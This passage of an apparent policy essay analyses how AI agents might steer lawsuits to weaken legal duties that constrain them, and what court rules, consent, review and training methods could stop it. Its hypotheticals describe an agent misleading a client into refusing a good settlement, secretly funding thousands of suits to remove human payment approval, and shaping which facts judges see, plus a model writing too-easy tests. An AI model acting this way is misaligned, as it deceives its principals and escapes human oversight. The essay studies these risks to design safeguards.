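The principal may also never have asked for the change. In *Button*, seven people who were or had been plaintiffs in Virginia school cases testified that they hadn't known they were parties. They had signed the forms without reading or understanding them, although the Court saw no evidence that the NAACP was to blame. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented, worried that a lawyer whom the NAACP paid and directed might give up minor points that could win one family's case for the sake of major points that could win others. A parent might prefer to give the local school board more time, for fear that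 a direct attack on segregation would close the schools for years, and Harlan doubted that such a lawyer could advise that parent with undivided loyalty. The fear was realistic, because Prince Edward County had shut its public schools in 1959 to avoid desegregating them, and they stayed shut until 1964.

The majority answered that nobody had shown any conflict between the NAACP's aims and those of the people it helped. Nobody could assume the same of an AI agent, because its aims are harder to discover than those of an organisation with a public programme and elected leaders. According to Kolt and colleagues, the law of agency sometimes requires an agent to ask its principal for clarification. An agent seems to have an obvious reason to ask before using its principal's lawsuit to seek a new legal rule.

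### When the principal wants the change

A principal who has been asked may say yes. She has the right to sue, and if an agent helps her, its lack of rights seems to matter no more than a word processor's. An agent that refused to help anyone challenge a law would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, since large companies could still do so with human staff.

Law-following agents would also make the courts more important to people who want a law changed. Some people test a law by breaking it openly and defending themselves in court, but a law-following agent wouldn't help them do that. Kolt also fears that AI could one day detect and punish even the smallest offences, so that people who challenge a law are penalised before a court has heard them. If agents refused to help with lawful challenges as well, they could help only with lobbying and elections, which the court in *Button* recognised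 may be useless to a minority.

The principal's consent isn't always enough, because many laws protect other people. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues as saying that the law of agency assumes agents have their own duty to obey the law, partly so that principals can't profit by having agents harm others. A shop owner therefore can't authorise her agent to make illegal calls, but she can authorise it to help her ask a court to allow more calls, because the customers' interests can be defended there before anything changes. If nobody defends those interests, her consent is a much weaker justification.

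The objection therefore refutes the general claim that litigation with an agent's help is tampering. It doesn't apply when an agent acts without its principal's informed consent, or wins because the people who would lose from the change had no real chance to oppose it.

### A defence on a settled reading

Suppose courts have long held that a shop may call a customer four times a year. A customer who received four calls sues anyway, and the shop's AI agent drafts a defence for the shop's lawyer to sign.

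This is ordinary legal work, even though the agent is defending a rule it works under. If the shop wins, the limit stays at four calls and the agent can do nothing it couldn't do before. The agent also didn't choose the case, because the customer brought it.

The answer might change if the agent also drafted a request for the court to rule that calls to recent buyers don't count towards the limit. The shop's owner may want that ruling, and lawyers often make such requests, but she should know that she doesn't need it to win and that the court might respond by tightening the rule.

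### A good settlement refused

A small travel agency uses an agent to book flights. An airline, whose terms forbid automated booking, blocks the agent, and the agency sues for $100,000 in lost sales. The airline offers $80,000. The agency has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial and appeal would cost it $20,000, so continuing the case is worth $40,000 on average (0.6 × $100,000 − $20,000). The agent nevertheless advises the agency to refuse the offer, because a ruling could establish that AI agents may use websites that try to exclude them.

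Refusing costs the agency $40,000 on average, which could be worth paying if the precedent is valuable enough to the agency itself. With a 60% chance of winning, the agency would break even if a good precedent were worth about $67,000 to it. If losing would set a bad precedent that cost the agency as much as a good one would gain it, the good one would have to be worth $200,000, which is a lot for a small firm.

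The answer here depends on whether the agency's owner knows these figures and wants the precedent anyway. If she does, she is in the same position as the plaintiffs in *Heller*, who joined the lawsuit for the sake of the rule. If the agent tells her only that the offer is too low, it is misleading her, and she pays for a ruling that mostly benefits other agents and their developers. This resembles reward tampering quite closely, because the agent's task was to get the best result for its client and it sacrificed that result to change the rules it works under. The judge and the airline's lawyers can't prevent this because they don't know what the agent told its client.

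### Many small suits over the agent's own duties

A statute requires a person to approve every payment above $1,000 that an AI agent makes. A company has given its agent a budget for recovering small debts. The agent uses the money to fund 3,000 small-claims suits by shops whose banks held up payments that nobody had approved. Each shop asks for $200 and argues that the statute doesn't apply to repeat orders, which is a reasonable reading.

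Hiring a lawyer would cost a bank more than the $200 at stake, so most banks pay the claim or don't appear in court. The state, which has the best reason to defend the statute, isn't a party. If each suit takes a judge 20 minutes, the suits use 1,000 hours of court time. Small-claims rulings bind no other court, but the agent can pick a shop that lost despite good facts and pay for its appeal. The bank has little reason to defend a $200 judgment, so the appeals court may hear only one side, as the Supreme Court did in *Miller*.

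This is the closest of the three cases to tampering. The company never authorised the campaign, nobody with a stake in human approval is in court, and the number of suits makes it hard to notice that they are connected. The agent also benefits directly, because the ruling would remove a human check on its payments.

Existing law might not stop it. *Button* lists harassing large companies "through a multiplicity of small claims" among the traditional misuses of the courts. But in antitrust cases, under *BE&K*, a suit loses its protection only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and the plaintiff wants to hurt a competitor through the process of suing, not through the result. The shops' claims are reasonable, and the agent wants the result. *BE&K* left open whether the labour board may punish reasonable suits brought only to impose legal costs, but that isn't the agent's purpose.

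The case would look much more like *Loper Bright* if the company's directors had openly decided to support a single shop's suit and the state's attorney general had defended the statute in court. The ruling could still remove a human check on AI agents, so a developer might reasonably not want its agent to choose the case. But the directors would have made the decision to sue, and the state would have been able to oppose them.

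## Which rules for courts and for agents could limit self-serving litigation?

The law that requires a person to approve every payment above $1,000 is a good test for possible safeguards. Suppose a distributor of medical supplies uses an AI agent that makes 400 payments above $1,000 each month to suppliers for repeat orders. At five minutes each, the approvals take about 33 hours of staff time a month, and they occasionally stop a payment to a fraudster posing as a supplier.

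The distributor also asks the agent for advice on two disputes, both left over from an older AI system that paid bills without asking anyone. In one, a bank refused to release a repeat payment for bandages because nobody had approved it, and a hospital ran short. In the other, the old system sent $60,000 to a fraudster, and the real supplier still wants its money. The agent advises the distributor to pay the supplier and sue the bank. An appeals court hears about the hospital but not the fraud, and rules that repeat orders don't need approval.

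The agent has helped to remove a human check on its own payments without anyone lying to the court, and the distributor may be delighted. But the judges never saw the case that best explained why the check existed.

### What judges can refuse to hear

Federal courts decide only real disputes. If an agent secretly paid both the distributor and the bank, a judge could dismiss the case under *Johnson*, the precedent about the landlord who had his tenant sue him. *Johnson* doesn't apply to the actual case, because the bank really does deny that it owes anything. It also doesn't help when an opponent is real but weak. An appeals court can appoint a lawyer to argue a side that nobody is defending, but the judges first have to notice that an argument is missing.

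Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure holds the signer of a filing responsible for it and forbids suits meant to harass or delay. It expressly permits a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law, so an honest test case complies with it. Under a stricter version in force from 1983 to 1993, judges had to punish every violation, and critics complained that judges used it against civil rights plaintiffs with novel claims. Judges may now decide whether to impose a penalty, and an opponent who wants one must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing.

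The sham-litigation exception, which removes the First Amendment's protection from baseless suits, wouldn't cover the distributor's reasonable claim either. When a plaintiff has filed a long series of suits, some appeals courts ask whether it filed them without caring if they had merit. The company in *BE&K* had accused the unions of filing many such suits against it. The Ninth Circuit rejected that accusation in 1994 because the unions had won 15 of the 29 cases. An agent that funded 3,000 small claims and won most of them would pass the same test.

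Courts could also limit floods of filings more crudely, by withdrawing a person's access to electronic filing. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) describes a draft rule that would give people without lawyers this access by default but let a court withdraw it from a particular person. That could stop somebody like Donald Sauve, who sent one court dozens of papers, but not an agent that spread its suits over hundreds of clients who each filed once.

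### Settling before and after a ruling

A party that loses an appeal may want to settle and have the ruling erased. U.S. Bancorp tried this after the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in a shopping mall's bankruptcy. It settled after the Supreme Court had agreed to review the decision, then asked the justices to vacate it. In *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the Court refused, writing that precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants". It held that a settlement justifies vacating a judgment under review only in exceptional circumstances.

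That rule protects only existing rulings, and the distributor paid the supplier before any judge had ruled. Trial judges also have more freedom than appeals courts to vacate their own judgments after a settlement.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, 2026) recommends an amendment that would make clear that a plaintiff may withdraw one claim and keep the rest, as many courts already allow. The change makes sense for lawsuits with many parties and claims, but it would also help a litigant drop the claim most likely to produce an unfavorable precedent.

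Courts could instead require a judge to approve any settlement that leaves an important legal question open. The supplier might then wait years for its $60,000 so that the public could have a precedent, which would be hard to justify to the supplier.

### Who paid for the case, and who wrote the brief

A judge who knows who is behind a case can look harder for arguments that nobody has made. But the federal courts have no general rule on disclosing who pays for a lawsuit. Vance reports that a proposal has been on her committee's agenda for more than a decade. When the committee met in autumn 2026, one member still doubted that a rule was feasible or necessary, according to Law360's *6th Circ.'s Sutton Floats Class Action Limits At Judiciary Panel*. New Jersey's federal trial court has its own disclosure rule, North Carolina passed a statute in 2026, and a California law takes effect on 1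 January 2027.

Where no such rule applies, an opponent who suspects that a funder is involved has to ask the judge to order disclosure. National Law Review's *An Empirical Analysis of Litigation Funding in the Federal Courts*, which argues against a general rule, counts 163 federal rulings on these requests. Judges refused 89 of the requests, and the opponent got the funding agreement in only 19 cases. Supporters of a rule reply that the agreement is what matters. National Law Review's *Federal Rulemaking Committee Should Require Disclosure of Litigation Funders* (2026) claims that many agreements require the funder's approval before a plaintiff can accept a settlement.

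How well the rule limits self-serving litigation depends largely on how it defines a funder. Law360 describes funders as investors who take a share of the settlement or judgment, while Peter Thiel described his support for Hulk Hogan's suit as philanthropy. A definition based on taking a share of the proceeds would miss a funder who wants a precedent rather than money, and an agent that gives advice but pays nothing. Even a broader definition would not settle what a court should do with the information, a question raised in a memo for the autumn meeting.

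At least one AI developer supports disclosure of litigation funding, though probably to protect itself as a defendant. *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule* (Boysen, 2026) reports that Anthropic joined Amazon, Walmart and other companies in asking the judiciary for stricter requirements.

Appellate Rule 29 already requires a private group that files an amicus brief in the appeals courts to disclose whether a party or its lawyers wrote or paid for any of it. The group must also name anyone else who gave money for the brief, apart from its own members and lawyers. A stricter version, which was on course to take effect on 1 December 2026 but didn't, would have made organisations name any member who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 for the brief. Eid explains that a funder could otherwise join a group just to pay for a brief under the group's name.

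Senior judges worried about the members' privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court had stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list because exposure could frighten members away. The rulemakers therefore withdrew the proposal in March 2026 and removed that requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026) reports that the committee overseeing all the federal rules unanimously approved the new version in June. The new version still needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, so it can't take effect before December 2027.

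The revised Rule 29 would require a group less than a year old to disclose its creation date, which might expose organisations set up just to file briefs. It would do little about an agent that drafted fifty briefs for fifty established organisations, because the rule doesn't require a brief to name an outsider who helps write it without funding it or working for a party. The rule also doesn't apply in trial courts, such as the one that accepted 56 briefs in the OpenAI litigation.

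### Letting other people answer

Suppliers would lose some protection against fraud if repeat orders no longer needed approval. To defend the rule fully, they would have to intervene, which means joining the case as a party. An intervenor at trial can present evidence and can appeal if it has its own standing.

Eid's committee is drafting a rule on intervention in appeals. The draft requires most outsiders to show an interest in the case beyond the precedent it would set, and directs those who can't to file an amicus brief instead. Most suppliers would have to take the amicus route. The draft would let a state join to defend the validity of its law, but the distributor asked only for a narrow reading of the approval law and didn't challenge its validity, so the state might have to meet the same conditions as a private party.

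These limits exist because almost everyone has an interest in some precedent, and a case with hundreds of parties might never end. A smaller change would be to notify the state's attorney general whenever someone asks a court to narrow a law on the supervision of AI agents. The attorney general could then tell the judges about the frauds that approvals had stopped. Federal courts already require such notice when a party challenges the constitutionality of a statute and the government isn't in the case.

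If the court narrows the duty anyway, the legislature can restore it by adding the words "including repeat orders" to the statute. Few rulings are easier to override, but legislators have to learn of this one and find time for a bill. Until they pass one, agents throughout the circuit can pay for repeat orders without asking anyone.

Restricting each ruling to a smaller territory would limit the damage it could do. Law360 reports that Judge Jeffrey Sutton has proposed a similar limit for class actions that seek injunctions against government policies. Such an injunction might apply only in the judge's circuit. A campaign that found one friendly judge would then free fewer agents from a federal rule, but people elsewhere would also have to wait longer for relief from an unlawful rule.

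### When the adviser has a stake in the ruling

Most court rules apply only after somebody has filed something, but lawyers' ethics rules already apply when a client is deciding which case to bring. Most American states base their ethics rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Model Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if there is a significant risk that a personal interest will materially limit her work for a client. She may usually continue only if she reasonably believes she can still represent the client well and the client consents in writing after learning the risks and the alternatives.

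An AI adviser isn't a lawyer, so Model Rule 1.7 doesn't bind it. A lawyer who uses one must make reasonable efforts under Model Rule 5.3 to ensure that help from nonlawyers is compatible with her own obligations. A developer could also train the agent to follow Rule 1.7 anyway. The distributor's agent would then have to explain that suing the bank could end human approval for most of its payments, and that paying the supplier would keep the fraud out of court. It would also have to mention that the distributor could ask a human lawyer instead.

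The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a lawyer, who usually knows whether she owns shares in the opponent's company. Nobody can yet reliably check whether an agent has aims of its own, and an agent without any may have no personal interest to disclose. It would be safer to assume a conflict whenever a case concerns a duty that specifically limits AI agents. The warning should also come from a person or a standard text, because an agent with a real conflict could word its own warning to get the answer it wanted.

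A popular model would also have many clients. The commentary on Rule 1.7 generally allows a lawyer to argue for opposite readings of a law in different courts for different clients, but there is a conflict if a victory for one client is likely to seriously weaken the other's case. The distributor and the supplier might well consult the same model. A law firm searches its client list for such conflicts, but a developer could find them only by examining its customers' confidential conversations.

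Lawyers in the same firm share many conflicts of interest under Model Rule 1.10, although a purely personal interest often doesn't disqualify a colleague. It makes more sense to assume that copies of one model share every conflict, because they have the same training and would all gain from the same ruling. A second opinion from another copy therefore adds little protection.

### Fixing the law at a certain date

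Designers could also try to stop court rulings from changing what the agent may do. Suppose the developer tells the agent to obey the law as it stood on 1 January 2027. After the ruling on repeat orders, the agent still asks for approval, so it has gained no freedom by choosing the bandages case.

The drawback is that the agent doesn't adapt when the law changes. If the legislature repeals the approval requirement because banks have found a better way to stop fraud, the agent will go on using 33 hours of staff time a month to obey a law that no longer exists. If a new law requires the distributor to telephone the supplier before any payment to a new bank account, the agent won't make the call. The distributor must still obey the new law, so it would have to make the calls itself or stop using the agent for those payments.

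Supporters of legal alignment want agents to follow current law rather than the law as of a fixed date. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could look up the law in regularly updated databases for each jurisdiction, and *Law-Following AI* expects agents to consult lawyers in hard cases.

A later ruling can also change what the law on a fixed date is taken to mean. In *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a ruling on a statute's meaning settles "what the statute meant before as well as after the decision". The agent could therefore use a later ruling to argue that repeat orders never needed approval, even on 1 January 2027. To prevent this, the developer would have to freeze court decisions as of that date, along with the statutes.

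The developer could not solve the problem by moving the date forward every January either, because the agent would still adopt the ruling within a year. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the telephone example, a one-year delay reduces the value of a lasting gain by only 10%. An agent that worked for the distributor's long-term profit would therefore keep almost all of its incentive to sue.

### Tightening at once, loosening after review

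A compromise lets the agent adopt stricter rules immediately but makes it wait for a person to accept looser ones. The table compares this with the simpler designs.

| What happens | Agent follows current law | Agent follows the law of 1 January 2027 | Agent tightens at once and loosens after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court exempts repeat orders from approval | Stops asking | Keeps asking | Keeps asking until a reviewer accepts the ruling |
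| The legislature repeals the approval law | Stops asking | Keeps asking | Keeps asking until a reviewer accepts the repeal |
| A new law requires a call before paying into a new account | Calls | Doesn't call | Calls |

Review does little if the reviewer checks only that the ruling is genuine. An agent that expected reviewers to accept nine rulings in ten would keep about nine-tenths of its incentive, minus some reduction for the delay. The reviewer also has to check how the ruling came about. If no copy of the agent helped choose the case, she could accept the ruling quickly. In the distributor's case, she would look at which disputes the agent had advised the distributor to settle and find the $60,000 fraud. She might then let the agent pay for repeat orders without approval only if the supplier's bank account hadn't changed.

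It isn't always clear whether a ruling tightens the law. Suppose a court requires agents to tell the bank about any suspected fraud. The ruling adds a duty to report but weakens the agent's duty to keep its client's affairs confidential. The developer could send every mixed ruling to a reviewer, but that would also delay some new protections.

Courts also loosen the law to protect people's rights. If a court struck down a ban on political images because it violated free speech, an agent waiting for review would keep refusing to make lawful pictures. It would help to set a deadline, with a looser rule taking effect after, say, 60 days unless the reviewer gave written reasons for holding it back. Repeals by a legislature could clear review faster, since an agent that only chooses lawsuits has played no part in them.

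An agent should immediately and automatically adopt a stricter ruling only if the ruling binds the agent's principal, either as precedent or as a court order against the principal. If the agent adopted every strict ruling by a trial judge, a competitor could severely restrict it nationwide by winning one case.

Choosing the reviewer may be the hardest part. The distributor wants to recover its 33 hours, and the developer can sell more agents if they need less supervision. An outside reviewer would be more independent, but a private body that could stop an agent from doing lawful things would also need to be held accountable.

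### Asking the principal, or keeping the agent out

Another safeguard would require an agent to get its principal's informed consent before helping with any case about the agent's own duties. The distributor's managers would have to know that the suit could end most approvals, and that settling the fraud claim would affect what the judges heard. This would prevent an agent from using their lawsuit for purposes they didn't know about, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the ruling, because the managers might want it.

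The approval requirement also needs to apply narrowly. If an agent's own duties include every law that would make the same action illegal for a human, they include almost all laws, even contract and traffic law. Managers who had to approve the agent's help with every dispute would soon approve everything without reading it. The requirement could be limited to disputes over laws written for AI agents and laws that help people supervise them. That would exclude the limit on marketing calls, which a human caller would have the same interest in loosening.

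Even with a good trigger, the agent can influence the decision through the facts it presents. If it described the bandages at length and called the fraud "a small payment error", the managers would consent without being well informed. In important cases, a person should therefore read the original documents.

A stricter design would bar the agent from advising on such cases at all, much as a judge steps aside from a case she has a stake in. In the example, a human lawyer would compare the two disputes. She might choose the same case, but not to free the agent.

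A complete ban on agents helping with such lawsuits would most hurt people without lawyers. A small shop whose bank had frozen a payment would get no help from its agent, even if the law clearly favored the shop. The agent may also be the only source of information about how the payments worked. A better rule would let the agent supply records and explain settled law, but leave decisions about suing, settling and appealing to someone else. A human lawyer making those decisions would have to do so without asking another copy of the model what to decide.

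### Keeping records of the agent's advice

A developer could have the agent record each recommendation, the reasons for it, and whether the case concerned a duty of AI agents. A reviewer could then compare the agent's advice in cases about such duties with its advice in similar cases about other matters.

Suppose an insurer has 40 claims that raise the approval rule, all with facts that would make a bad precedent for agents. The agent advises settlement in half of comparable claims that don't involve the rule, but in 30 of these 40. If the rule made no difference, the agent would advise settlement 30 or more times in only about one in a thousand such sets.

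The insurer may itself benefit from a looser rule, so the pattern doesn't establish the agent's motive. A reviewer would have to estimate how much the precedent was worth to the insurer and check whether the agent's advice went further than that value justified. The distributor's two disputes are also far too few to show a pattern. The developer could combine records from thousands of clients, but many of those records would contain confidential legal strategy.

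Disclosure to the court raises the same difficulty. According to Law360, the memo on litigation funding warned that a rule covering communications with lawyers could create serious problems for the confidentiality of legal work. After Judge Rakoff's ruling on a defendant's conversations with Claude, companies may also fear that opponents will obtain their agents' records, and so prefer agents that keep none. A workable rule might require the agent's operator to keep the records and let only an independent auditor see them. The court could receive a short statement that an AI system helped choose the case.

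### Training that removes the incentive

Developers may be able to train an agent so that it has nothing to gain from changing the law. One method is current-reward optimisation, described in the paper on reward tampering by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues. The agent evaluates every plan by its current reward function, including the parts it would carry out after that function had changed.

The developer of a law-following agent would apply the idea to the law. When the agent considers suing the bank, it uses today's law to judge the unapproved payments it could make in three years' time. Those payments count as violations, so they add nothing to the value of the lawsuit. Once the court has ruled, the agent follows the new law, so it doesn't keep obeying repealed statutes as it would if it were bound to the law as of a fixed date.

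In one version of the method, the agent judges its future conduct by the present law. If it foresees that it will later follow a looser law, it has a reason to prevent the change. It might choose cases that keep the approval rule in force, or advise its principal to oppose a sensible repeal. Everitt and colleagues address the same problem with reward functions by having the agent plan as if it would keep pursuing its current reward. An agent that treated law this way would have no reason to push it either way, but would plan badly for foreseeable changes. If the approval law were due to expire in January, the agent might still hire someone in December to approve payments for the next two years.

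The method also doesn't cover the distributor's other gains from the ruling. If the distributor has a second AI system that pays bills, the ruling saves money there too, and an agent that works for the distributor's profit will count that saving. The developer would have to make the agent judge other systems' future payments by today's law as well.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a different approach, called path-specific objectives. The designers choose something that the agent shouldn't try to control, such as a user's opinions, and reward the agent only for effects that don't come from changing that thing. To protect the law in this way, the developer would score the agent's advice as if the law had developed without the agent's influence. Damages from the bank would still count, but the hours saved by the ruling wouldn't.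 If an unrelated company had won the same ruling, the savings would count in full.

Calculating that score requires estimating what the courts would have done without the agent. That may be possible for one lawsuit, but it is much harder when copies of the agent advise thousands of litigants. Removing the incentive also doesn't correct a model that leans towards narrow readings by accident.

A simpler method is to reward the agent only for how good its advice looks when given. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. When training rewarded the final result, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. It didn't learn to do this when training scored each step separately and judged the tests by how useful they seemed. An experienced lawyer could likewise score the agent's advice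 about the two disputes without knowing how the courts later ruled.

This would keep the agent from learning by trial and error which cases loosen its limits. But its advice would improve only as far as the lawyer could recognise good advice, and she might rate a clever choice of test case highly. The developer would have to tell her to mark such advice down when the case concerned the agent's own supervision, and she would need to see the settled disputes as well as the one that went to court.
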